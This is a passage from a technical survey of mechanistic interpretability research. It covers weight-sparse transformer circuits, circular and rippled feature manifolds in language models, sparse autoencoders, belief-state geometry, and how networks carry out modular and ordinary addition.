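Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many coordinates.

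They wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens, and searched for the smallest part of the model that could do each one. They removed a neuron or coordinate by fixing it at its average value. At the same level of accuracy, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance.

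One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The full circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to both kinds of quotation mark, while another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. At the end of the string, the head attends to the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal, whose sign determines the closing mark. The circuit is close to a RASP program with one `select` and one `aggregate`.

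Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an open-bracket signal over all the preceding tokens, and a later head compares the average with a threshold. If the circuit works this way, long lists should make the model fail. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 would separate them. But in a nested list of 40 tokens, two open brackets average only 0.05, and the model should wrongly close just one. Gao and colleagues found that long lists do cause this error in the complete model. Predicting a surprising mistake on new inputs is much better evidence for a circuit than fitting the examples used to extract it.

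Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. They may use the same kind of average, but other methods could fail on long lists too, so the shared error doesn't establish this.

For a model of a given size, making the weights sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model larger improves both, but Gao and colleagues haven't managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Matching a dense model's ability takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, so they don't expect sparse models to replace frontier models.

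To learn about ordinary models, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with small networks called bridges that translate activations between the two. They changed the quote-type signal in the sparse model from double to single and used a bridge to apply the corresponding change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to output a single quote. The effect was weaker in a second task, deciding whether a line of code should end in a colon. These tests show that a feature in the sparse model can be used to find a useful direction in the dense one, but not that the dense model has the same small circuit.

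Even in the sparse models, a small circuit may not be what the whole model uses. The search looks for any part that does the task well when the rest is fixed at its average, so it could find a part that works alone but does something different when the whole model runs. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication from a research programme run by Anthropic, reproduces the main results but presents evidence that the extracted circuits don't match the models' computation. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their removal test is imperfect and that full confidence would require stricter tests. A part can also do different things on different inputs, and *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* addresses this by using language models to interpret individual weights over the entire training distribution.

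### How far the comparison with electronic circuits goes

The quote-closing circuit resembles an electronic circuit in that its parts have distinct functions and fixed weights connect them. We can also follow a signal from input to output and predict what happens if we cut a connection.

The circuit's signals are continuous, so it is closer to analogue electronics than to a logic chip. In the bracket circuit, the strength of a single signal represents how deeply the list is nested, so knowing only whether the signal is on would not be enough to determine the depth. Gao and colleagues also found that larger circuits still spread some concepts over several nodes that have other functions too.

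In an ordinary model, transcoder features share one residual stream, so nearly any two of them in different layers have a nonzero connection, whereas two components on a circuit board are either connected or not. Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature that makes a model name a game, and many were to features for apparently unrelated concepts. A connection has no effect if its two features are never active on the same input.

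They filtered out these connections by multiplying each weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features are active together. Many more of the top connections then made sense. But this also removes important connections that keep a feature off. If one feature always suppresses another, the two are never active together, so the weight between them is multiplied by zero.

Attention creates another difference from electronic circuits, because the positions that exchange information change from one prompt to the next. Electronic circuits can also reroute signals, but their diagrams include the switches, while an attribution graph with fixed attention patterns shows only the route taken on one prompt.

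It is also unclear where a circuit in a language model ends. *Collection of some mech interp knowledge about transformers*, a researcher's informal notes, says that a few components rarely explain a behaviour, and that adding more keeps improving the explanation slightly. The researcher concludes that the field hasn't yet found the right units. Lindsey and colleagues traced many circuits in Haiku and suspect that only an overwhelmingly large graph could describe its mechanisms faithfully. If so, better units might make the graph smaller, but any circuit small enough to read will still depend partly on how much of the behaviour people are willing to leave unexplained.

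## When is a feature a curve rather than a single direction?

Attribution graphs may be so large partly because their units are too small. If a model represents a quantity such as the time of year along a curve in activation space, a method that looks for single directions will split the curve into pieces and list each piece as a separate feature. Researchers call a curve or surface like this a feature manifold.

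### Weekdays on a circle

Any two directions span a plane, so a two-dimensional pattern could just be two ordinary features side by side. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, proposed a way to tell the difference. They define a feature as a function that assigns a list of numbers to each input on which it is active. A feature is reducible if we can rotate and shift its coordinates, then split them into two groups, a and b, so that at least one of these conditions holds:

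- The groups are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)·p(b). Latitude and longitude might be an example.
- The feature is a mixture of cases that never occur together, and one of these cases takes up fewer dimensions. A separate direction for each breed of dog would be an example.

A two-dimensional feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes its coordinates independent and no large group of its points lies on a line. A circle is irreducible. When one coordinate of a point on a circle of radius 1 is 0.6, the other must be 0.8 or −0.8, so the coordinates aren't independent, and rotating the circle doesn't change this. A line crosses a circle at most twice, so no large group of the circle's points lies on a line.

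Real activations are too noisy for a strict test, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The first is the smallest amount of information that the coordinates share under any rotation, and the second is the largest fraction of points that fits in a narrow band around a line. They grouped sparse autoencoder features that pointed in similar directions and reconstructed activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, they found circles of weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century, each in order, with one group for each circle. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th respectively out of 1,000 on the combined scores. Mistral 7B also had circles for weekdays and months.

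To find out whether models use the circles, the researchers asked them questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about as many as it would by guessing.

They then fitted a linear probe that maps the activation at the weekday's token to the point (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)), where α is the number of the day. To change Monday to Thursday, they moved the activation to Thursday's point on the circle and replaced its components outside the circle's plane with their average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. When they tried points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended on the angle.

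The plane of the circle therefore gives the model enough information to determine the day. But averaging out everything else also removed any copies of that information elsewhere, so we don't know how much the model relies on the circle without this intervention.

Seven points on a circle could still be seven separate features, so Engels and colleagues looked at phrases such as "very late on Monday". In Mistral, these lay further towards Tuesday, as we would expect if the model represents time as a continuous quantity.

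### Counting the characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) is the most detailed study of a feature manifold. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line in fixed-width text. Suppose the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42. Adding a space and the word "tin" would bring the line to 46, which fits, but a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51. Haiku receives only tokens and can't see the page, so it has to count the characters in the line, work out the limit from earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word.

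Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for every character count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95 percent of their variance. Yet a linear probe on an early layer explained 98.5 percent of the variance in the count, which on its own would suggest that the count is stored along a single direction. Both results can be true of a curve such as a helix. Its height rises steadily, so a linear probe can read it, but the curve also turns in two other dimensions.

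They also found ten dictionary features (from a relative of the sparse autoencoder) that respond to the count. Each is active over a range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider for higher counts. Usually two features are active at a time, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between them. Together, the ten features reproduce the curve well, with slight kinks.

### Why the curve ripples

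Giving each count its own dimension would use 150 dimensions for one quantity. One dimension would be too few, because the model has to keep neighbouring counts such as 41 and 42 some minimum distance apart to distinguish them despite noise. The point for 150 would then be at least 149 times that distance from the point for 1. Transformers handle such large differences badly, and normalisation removes much of the difference in length.

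A curve in a few dimensions is a compromise. We can see how it works in a simplified version of Gurnee and colleagues' toy model, which places each value at an angle θ on a circle and gives it five coordinates:

v(θ) = (0.45, 0.63 cos θ, 0.63 sin θ, 0.63 cos 2θ, 0.63 sin 2θ)

The last two coordinates go round twice while the previous two go round once, which adds ripples to the circle. The table compares the cosine similarity of two values on an ordinary circle and on the rippled one.

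| Angle between the values | Ordinary circle | Rippled circle |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 36° | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 72° | 0.31 | 0 |
| 108° | −0.31 | −0.25 |
| 144° | −0.81 | 0 |
| 180° | −1 | 0.2 |

On the rippled circle, similarity falls faster at first, so nearby values are easier to tell apart, but values on opposite sides become slightly similar again. Gurnee and colleagues call this ringing, and found it in Haiku's count vectors. They point out that it is interference in superposition, viewed geometrically. Ripples also appeared when they simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, with each point attracted to its near neighbours and repelled by the rest. So the shape can arise just from packing many ordered values into few dimensions.

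### Comparing two counts by rotation

The extra dimensions also let the model compare the count with the line width. An attention head compares vectors by taking dot products, and if the count and the width each had only one dimension, the dot product would multiply the two numbers. A line with 42 characters and a limit of 50 would score 2,100. With a limit of 80, it would score 3,360, although it has far more room left. No threshold on this score could detect that a line is nearly full.

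On the toy curve, rotating the first circle by an angle φ and the second by 2φ turns v(θ) into v(θ + φ) for every θ. The same matrix can therefore turn the vector for 42 into the vector for 50, and the vector for 72 into the vector for 80. If the vector for the current character count is rotated this way, its dot product with the vector for the line width is largest when exactly eight characters remain, for any width.

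Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads in Haiku that do something close to this. In the residual stream, the probe vectors for a count and a width were most similar when the two numbers were equal, but even then their cosine similarity was only about 0.25. After one head's query and key weights transformed the vectors, the best matches had a similarity close to 1 and occurred when the count was slightly below the width. The head therefore attends to the previous line break when the current line is almost full. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

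Haiku uses several heads with different offsets to represent the number of characters remaining, because a single head's output is similar for 5 and 17. The heads' outputs add up to an evenly spaced curve, and two dimensions capture 92 percent of its variance. Near the end of the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in nearly orthogonal subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. The boundary computed from average activations distinguished the two cases in real text with a score of 0.91, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

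The researchers tested the account by intervening on the model's activations. Deleting the character-count subspace greatly increased Haiku's loss when the next token was a line break, and had little effect otherwise. Replacing the count within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line, as was replacing the number of characters remaining.

Some of the counting heads normally attend to the previous line break, but in records of code changes they attend to the string "@@". The researchers also predicted that inserting this string into ordinary text would cause a mistake. When they tried it, the string drew the heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the model's prediction of the next one. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect. The averages used to describe the curve don't imply this disruption, so it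 is good evidence that these heads do the counting.

### What sparse autoencoders do with a curve

Engels and colleagues found their circles by grouping sparse autoencoder features, and Gurnee and colleagues also started from learned features. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, asked how well autoencoders represent such shapes in the first place. They distinguish three outcomes:

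- In capture, a small fixed group of features spans the subspace that contains the manifold, and the same group is active for every point on it.
- In shattering, different features represent different pieces, with almost no overlap.
- In dilution, many redundant features overlap, and no small group accounts for the whole manifold.

The penalty on total strength works against capture. If the autoencoder has spare features, the penalty favours giving parts of a curve their own directions, just as it favours giving red squares their own direction.

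Bhalla and colleagues first tested autoencoders on artificial data made by adding up points from 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres and helices. An autoencoder captured the manifolds best when it could use about four features at a time. With fewer, it shattered them, and with many more, it diluted them.

They then trained five types of autoencoder on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B and examined manifolds for concepts such as colours, temperatures, weekdays and years. None of the autoencoders achieved compact capture. Adding features kept improving the reconstruction of a manifold well past the number of dimensions it occupied. On the manifold for years, most autoencoders had some features for the last digit, which were active on every tenth year, and others for the decade. The geometry was preserved only in the combined activity of many features.

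This makes it harder to find manifolds by grouping features. When two features cover different parts of a curve, their directions need not be similar. In a small test with nine features for colours, weekdays and temperatures, cosine similarity, which Engels and colleagues had used, failed to sort the features into the right groups. Bhalla and colleagues got better results from an Ising model, which they fitted to records of which features were active. It gives each pair of features a coupling:

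p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is 1 if feature i is active and −1 if it isn't, and hᵢ accounts for how often it is active. A strongly positive Jᵢⱼ means two features tend to be active together, and a strongly negative one means they tend not to be. Both can be signs of a shared manifold, since features that span a curve together are active at the same time, while features that each cover a separate piece of it are active at different times. The method recovered known manifolds and found a new one that represents how uncertain a scientific measurement is. But Bhalla and colleagues call it a workaround, because diluted features give mixed signals.

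### Looking for a curve directly

If we know which concept we are looking for, we don't need an autoencoder. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) assumes that an activation is the sum of a part φ(z), which depends only on the concept's value z, and a part for everything else. Its method, the Manifold Probe, has two steps.

An ordinary linear probe has a fixed target, such as the year a song came out. The Manifold Probe also learns the target. It searches for the smooth function f₁(z) that a linear function of the activation can predict best, then for another function f₂(z) that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. In the second step, it estimates the direction uₖ along which the model writes each function, which gives

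φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

Modell applied this method to Llama 2 7B, using the titles of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. The first function was almost identical to the year, as earlier work on linear probes would suggest. Combinations of the first five functions roughly separated the decades, although each combination explained only 34 to 44 percent of its target's variance. For places in the United States, the same method produced functions that picked out individual states.

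The curve also provides a steering vector for each year. For example, adding φ(1975) to the activation at the end of a title should make the model more likely to give a date near 1975. This had some success, with the largest effects at layers 8 and 14, but it no longer worked by layer 20.

In a large model, the method needs tens of thousands of labelled examples, and it assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the activation. That assumption can't be quite true of release dates because musical styles change over time, so some of the curve could reflect genre.

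### Shapes from the statistics of language

Circles and rippled curves turn up in models with different architectures, so they may come from the training data. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) start by observing that how often two months appear near each other in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, so January and March appear together about as often as June and August. They call this translation symmetry because shifting both months by the same amount leaves the statistics unchanged.

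Word embedding methods such as word2vec learn only from how often pairs of words appear together. Karkada and colleagues use an earlier result that these methods approximately find the main eigenvectors of a matrix M, whose entry for words i and j is close to log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ). Pᵢⱼ is the probability that the two words appear near each other, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their individual frequencies. Each eigenvector, scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue, gives one coordinate of every word's embedding.

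Consider just the four seasons, and suppose that the entry in M is 3 for a season with itself, 1 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones. Apart from one coordinate that is the same for all four, the vectors are:

| Season | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1.22 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Summer | 0 | 1.22 | −0.5 |
| Autumn | −1.22 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Winter | 0 | −1.22 | −0.5 |

The first two coordinates place the seasons around a circle, and the third makes the circle ripple. Any matrix that looks the same after every shift of the calendar has sine and cosine waves as its eigenvectors, whatever its numbers. When the association between words fades smoothly with distance, slow waves get the largest coordinates, so the ripples are smaller than the circle. Years also form a rippled curve, but it is open because years don't wrap around. A linear probe can recover the year by combining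 the waves.

The predicted shapes closely matched those in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the internal representations of a large language model. When Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence in which two months appeared together, the circle still remained in embeddings of moderate size. They attribute this to the many other words whose use varies with the time of year, such as "snow", which would still appear near both January and February.

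The proofs cover word embeddings, so the evidence that the theory extends to language models is the observed match. The theory also doesn't directly explain Haiku's character counts, because the text has no words for them. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other kinds of symmetry. Its examples include major and minor chords, where the symmetries are transposition and inversion. The theory predicts that chord embeddings will contain the circle of fifths.

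### Shapes from tracking hidden states

A second account starts from the information needed to predict the next token. Suppose a machine with three hidden states produces text. State 1 outputs "a" 80 percent of the time, and the other two states each output it 10 percent of the time. An observer who initially considers the states equally likely should, after seeing "a", give them probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. If the machine then stays in its state with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves to one of the other two at random, the probabilities for the next step become 0.73, 0.135 and 0.135. Suppose the next token is "b", which state 2 outputs 80 percent of the time and the other states 10 percent. The probability of state 1 then falls to 0.38 and that of state 2 rises to 0.56.

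These three probabilities are the observer's belief state. They add up to 1, so each belief state is a point in a triangle. Each token maps the triangle onto a smaller region of itself, and a sequence of tokens applies these maps one after another. The belief states an observer can reach may therefore form a fractal, with smaller copies of the pattern inside larger ones.

Shai and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, trained a transformer on tokens generated by a process with three hidden states, without giving it the states themselves. They looked for the fractal that this theory predicts and found a close match in a two-dimensional subspace of the residual stream. Engels and colleagues consider this a clear case of a feature that has to be multi-dimensional, although only in a toy setting.

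*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) found a fractal after the attention step that didn't match the belief states, although the one in the final layer did. An ideal observer updates the probabilities one token at a time, but an attention head adds up contributions from all earlier tokens at once, with less weight on distant ones. So the architecture affects the intermediate shapes, even when the final shape is the one needed for prediction.

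In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B, an ordinary language model, long lists of random numbers from a normal distribution. After about a hundred numbers, the model's predictions roughly matched the distribution. Activations for different means lay along one curve, and activations for different spreads lay along another. When the mean suddenly changed from 300 to 700, the mean of the model's predictions adjusted quickly, but the predictions first broadened and took about 300 tokens to narrow again.

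The curvature matters for steering because a straight line between two points on a curve leaves the curve. On a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of a straight line between two points 120 degrees apart is only 0.5 from the centre. Sarfati and colleagues saw a similar effect when they steered from a mean of 300 towards 700. Halfway along the straight line, the mean was about 500, but the predictions were spread much too widely. Steering along the curve kept the spread much closer to the correct width. This supports Braun's suggestion that some steering vectors fail because a straight line is a poor approximation.

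The two accounts seem compatible. Co-occurrence statistics explain how a model might arrange a fixed set of words, and belief states explain how it might arrange the situations it infers from a particular text.

### What happens to the linear representation hypothesis

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah responded to Engels and colleagues by separating two claims that the hypothesis had combined. The first is that every feature is one-dimensional. The second is that features behave linearly, which means that a model represents several features together by adding their vectors and a stronger feature by lengthening its vector. Olah considers the second claim much more important because, if it were false, researchers would have to rethink basic questions such as how to interpret weights.

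A curve can satisfy the second claim. Each point on it defines a ray from the origin, such as the ray for Tuesday, and moving along the ray changes how strongly the feature is active without changing the day. In GPT-2, the radius of the weekday circle does seem to reflect intensity, as this predicts. A probe or steering vector for Tuesday alone can still work, since it only needs that one ray. Engels and colleagues accept this reading, and their revised hypothesis replaces each direction with a small subspace:

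x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …

Here each fᵢ is a short list of numbers instead of a single number, and the columns of the matrix Vᵢ span that feature's subspace. Different subspaces are nearly orthogonal.

Some features, at least weekdays in Mistral and character counts in Haiku, are not single directions. Both cases are still consistent with the claim that activations are sums of feature vectors.

Gurnee and colleagues say that the ten count features and the curve are equivalent descriptions of Haiku's count, apart from reconstruction error, but that the list of features imposes a "complexity tax". If the line width also had ten features, describing one attention head would take up to 100 weights between pairs of features. Together these weights form a single rotation with an offset, which is hard to see in a table of 100 numbers.

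Gurnee and colleagues still needed the features to find the curve. When they started with probes alone, they made little progress because they didn't know which quantities Haiku tracked or where. A curve is a simpler description only if somebody can name the variable that changes along it, which is easy for character counts and much harder for most concepts. Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable examples and couldn't tell whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

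### Position stored as length

One known case contradicts the second claim as well. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to read a sequence of tokens and then repeat it, which requires holding the whole sequence in one vector. Some networks gave each position its own subspace, which is a linear solution. But a network with 64 units used the same direction for a token wherever it occurred, and recorded the token's position by the length of the vector in that direction.

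Suppose the first token has a length of 1 and the second a length of 0.1. The network can output the first token by picking the largest component, remove it, and then find the second token in what is left. Csordás and colleagues call these onion representations, because the network peels off one layer at a time. With the tokens "cat" and "dog", there are four possible sequences:

| Sequence | Amount of "cat" | Amount of "dog" | Is the second token "dog"? |
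|---|---|---|---|
| cat cat | 1.1 | 0 | No |
| cat dog | 1 | 0.1 | Yes |
| dog cat | 0.1 | 1 | No |
| dog dog | 0 | 1.1 | Yes |

The four vectors lie on a straight line, and the answers along it alternate between no and yes. A linear probe can only split the line at one point, so it can't identify the second token, even though the vectors contain all the information needed. A longer "dog" vector means that "dog" came earlier, not that the "dog" feature is stronger, and giving the token a curve or a larger subspace wouldn't change that.

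So far, this result covers only small recurrent networks and random sequences. A transformer has less need for such a code because it keeps a separate vector for every token. *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (2026) examines whether a similar code appears for the sounds of real words, which follow regular patterns. It compares the onion code with a spiral code, in which a sound's vector both changes length and rotates with the sound's position in the word.

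## Does arithmetic inside a network follow a program?

A circle in activation space shows how a network stores a quantity, but not what the network does with it. Arithmetic is a good test case because we already know a program for it from school: add the digits in each column from right to left, and carry a 1 whenever a column's total reaches 10. If a network gives the right sums, the behaviour claim holds for this program, at least on the sums tested, but the mechanism claim may still be false because there are many other ways to add.

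### Adding by rotation

The best-understood case is a small transformer that does modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained it to add numbers modulo 113. The network learned to use trigonometry rather than the obvious program, which adds the two numbers and subtracts 113 if the result is 113 or more.

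We can follow the network's method on a clock with 12 numbers, 30 degrees apart. The number 7 is at 210 degrees and 8 is at 240. The angles add up to 450 degrees, which is one full turn plus 90 degrees, the position of 3. So 7 + 8 is 3 on this clock, without a separate step to subtract 12.

The network stores each number as a point on the circle, using the cosine and sine of its angle. To get the point for the sum, it uses two identities:

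cos(θₐ + θ_b) = cos θₐ cos θ_b − sin θₐ sin θ_b

sin(θₐ + θ_b) = sin θₐ cos θ_b + cos θₐ sin θ_b

The cosine and sine are −0.87 and −0.5 for 7, and −0.5 and −0.87 for 8. The first line gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and the second gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The point (0, 1) is at 90 degrees, the correct angle.

The multiplications are difficult for a transformer because most of its operations are weighted sums. Nanda and colleagues attributed the multiplications to the attention heads and the MLP. An attention head can multiply because it scales the values by attention weights, which depend on the input.

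The network then gives every possible answer c the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

where p is the modulus and k is the frequency, the number of times the numbers wind around the circle. On our clock, with k = 1, the answer 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9 scores −1. This step needs only a weighted sum of the cosine and sine that the network has already computed.

### Why the network uses several circles

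With p = 113, one frequency isn't enough to separate the right answer clearly from the others. If k is 14, each step of 1 is 14/113 of a turn, so eight steps come to 112/113 of a turn. An answer that is wrong by 8 therefore scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. The network deals with this by adding up the scores from several frequencies. The main network used five (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and three of them are enough to show the effect:

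| Answer is wrong by | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −0.99 | −0.42 | −0.41 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.96 | −0.65 | 1.30 |

Only the right answer gets the top score at every frequency.

### Testing the trigonometric account

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by replacing parts of the network with what the algorithm predicts. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing their outputs with the formula's values raised the loss by only 3 percent and left the accuracy unchanged. When the researchers kept only the five key frequencies in the output scores, the loss fell by 70 percent, so the rest was mostly noise. But when they edited the MLP's activations to remove the ten directions that carry those frequencies, the network did worse than random guessing. Four more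 networks, trained from different random weights, used the same method with three or four frequencies each.

This is strong evidence that the network's mechanism follows the trigonometric program. The network does not follow the obvious program, even though both programs give the same answers.

The network's history also shows why we can't identify a mechanism from correct answers alone. Nanda and colleagues trained it on about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorised these within about 1,400 passes through the data, but still failed on the other pairs. After around 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the other pairs quickly rose to nearly 100 percent, which is known as grokking. By then, the trigonometric circuit had been forming for thousands of passes. Barez and colleagues describe a later explanation, in which memorising and generalising circuits compete and weight decay favours the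 more efficient one. This explanation correctly predicted that a network could also lose its ability to generalise.

### The pizza algorithm

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) called this method the clock algorithm and asked whether similar networks always learn it. The researchers trained networks to add modulo 59. In one version, they fixed the attention weights so that the network couldn't use them to multiply. This network also placed the numbers on circles but combined them by a different method, which they named the pizza algorithm.

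The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers. On the 12-number clock, 7 and 8 add up to 3, and their midpoint lies at 225 degrees. The midpoint between 1 and 2, which also add up to 3, lies in the opposite direction, at 45 degrees. Every pair that adds up to 3 has its midpoint on this line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on. This requires absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily compute, rather than products of the inputs.

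The disadvantage is that the midpoint gets closer to the centre as the two numbers get further apart, which weakens the signal. The score for an answer c becomes

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The first factor is 0.97 for 7 and 8, and 0 for 1 and 7, which are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, even though the two pairs have different sums. No two numbers are exactly opposite when the modulus is odd, but nearly opposite pairs cause a similar problem, so a pizza network uses its other circles to get them right.

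This formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in the scores of the network with fixed attention, compared with 75 percent for the clock formula. The network gave the right answer 33 percent of the time with only one circle left and 91 percent with three. A network with ordinary attention was right every time with three circles, and its scores barely depended on the distance between the inputs. Zhong and colleagues also found networks that used neither algorithm.

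### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are both versions of one more abstract algorithm based on the Chinese remainder theorem. This theorem lets us identify a number from several remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

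A prime modulus like 113 can't be split this way, but the network can do something similar. In this account, each neuron responds to a set of answers close together on one circle, and the correct answer is the one supported by all the circles. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, six random frequencies are enough for a modulus of 113 to give a 90 percent chance that the right answer leads every other by at least a tenth of the maximum score. A modulus ten times as large requires eight. The proof assumes that the neurons follow sine waves, which matches what they found in trained networks.

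Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and conclude that the clock doesn't arise naturally. The input to each neuron, before the ReLU, is roughly the sum of one wave in a and another in b. They show that the inputs to a group of neurons form a disc, as in the pizza algorithm, if the two waves share a phase, and a torus (the surface of a doughnut) if the phases are independent. Neither case allows the clock's single circle. They also examined two of Zhong and colleagues' networks, one supposedly a clock and the other a pizza, and found discs in both. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the two designs also gave very similar results.

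The conflict is partly about which stage of the computation to look at. Nanda and colleagues found the cosine and sine of the sum in the neurons' outputs, after the ReLU. A ReLU can turn a sum of two waves into a signal that includes their product, so a disc before the ReLU is compatible with this finding. The new results mainly cast doubt on the idea that attention does the multiplication before the ReLU.

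Seiller's definition allows one program to implement both a detailed algorithm and a more abstract one. There is good evidence that all these networks fit the abstract description, in which they add on several circles and combine the results. The evidence for any particular account of the multiplication is much weaker.

### Columns and carries

The networks discussed so far treated each number as a single symbol, so the school method had no digits to work on. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer on ordinary addition of multi-digit numbers. This model came closer to the school method because it handled each digit of the answer separately, but it worked on the digits in parallel and used different algorithms for different positions. It also did badly on one rare type of sum, so even the behaviour claim was only approximately true.

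Writing the answer from left to right makes carrying harder. To write the first digit of 999 + 1, a model must already have computed that a carry passes through every column.

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a model to add six-digit numbers accurately and copied its weights into a larger model. They then trained the larger model mostly on subtraction, with some addition. It used the copied circuits for both tasks, much as a program can reuse a library function, although the researchers had inserted those circuits themselves.

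### Three accounts of addition in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from text. Researchers usually study sums in which each number is a single token, so the model must produce the whole answer in one step. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), this works with Llama 3.1 but not with GPT-2 or Qwen2.5 7B, which split most two- and three-digit numbers into several tokens. The results therefore describe how models add small numbers in one step, rather than how they work through long additions.

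In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues found a small set of MLP neurons, in Llama 3 8B and other models, that are important for arithmetic and seem to follow simple rules. A neuron might be active when one of the numbers, or the result, falls within a certain range or matches a pattern of digits. It then raises the scores of certain answers. For example, they classified a neuron in layer 30 as responding to results from 4 to 6, and the tokens it promotes most include "5", "05" and "005". No single neuron determines the answer, but small contributions from many neurons can add up to the right one. Disabling the neurons whose rules applied to a sum harmed accuracy more than disabling other neurons did. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than memorised sums or a general algorithm.

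In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark studied whole activation vectors instead and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that three medium-sized models add using the clock algorithm. They report that the models represent numbers on a generalised helix, which combines a straight line, along which larger numbers lie further out, with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A helix for the sum a + b has only nine parameters, but at some layers it described the activation at the last token better than 27 principal components did. In one model, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 built the helix for a + b, and those in layers 19 to 27 used it to produce an answer.

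This conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. The pizza algorithm also starts with numbers on circles and ends with a vector at the angle of their sum, although the vector's length varies. So finding a helix for the inputs and another for the sum doesn't show how the model computes the second from the first.

Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two parallel paths. One path combines the rough sizes of the numbers to narrow the answer to around 92. The other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5. This second path resembles a memorised table of single-digit sums. Together, the paths give 95. Neither uses the school method of carrying a 1 from one column to the next.

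### From August to February

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account so far, of how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. It represents months on a circle, so we might have expected it to start at August and go half a turn further.

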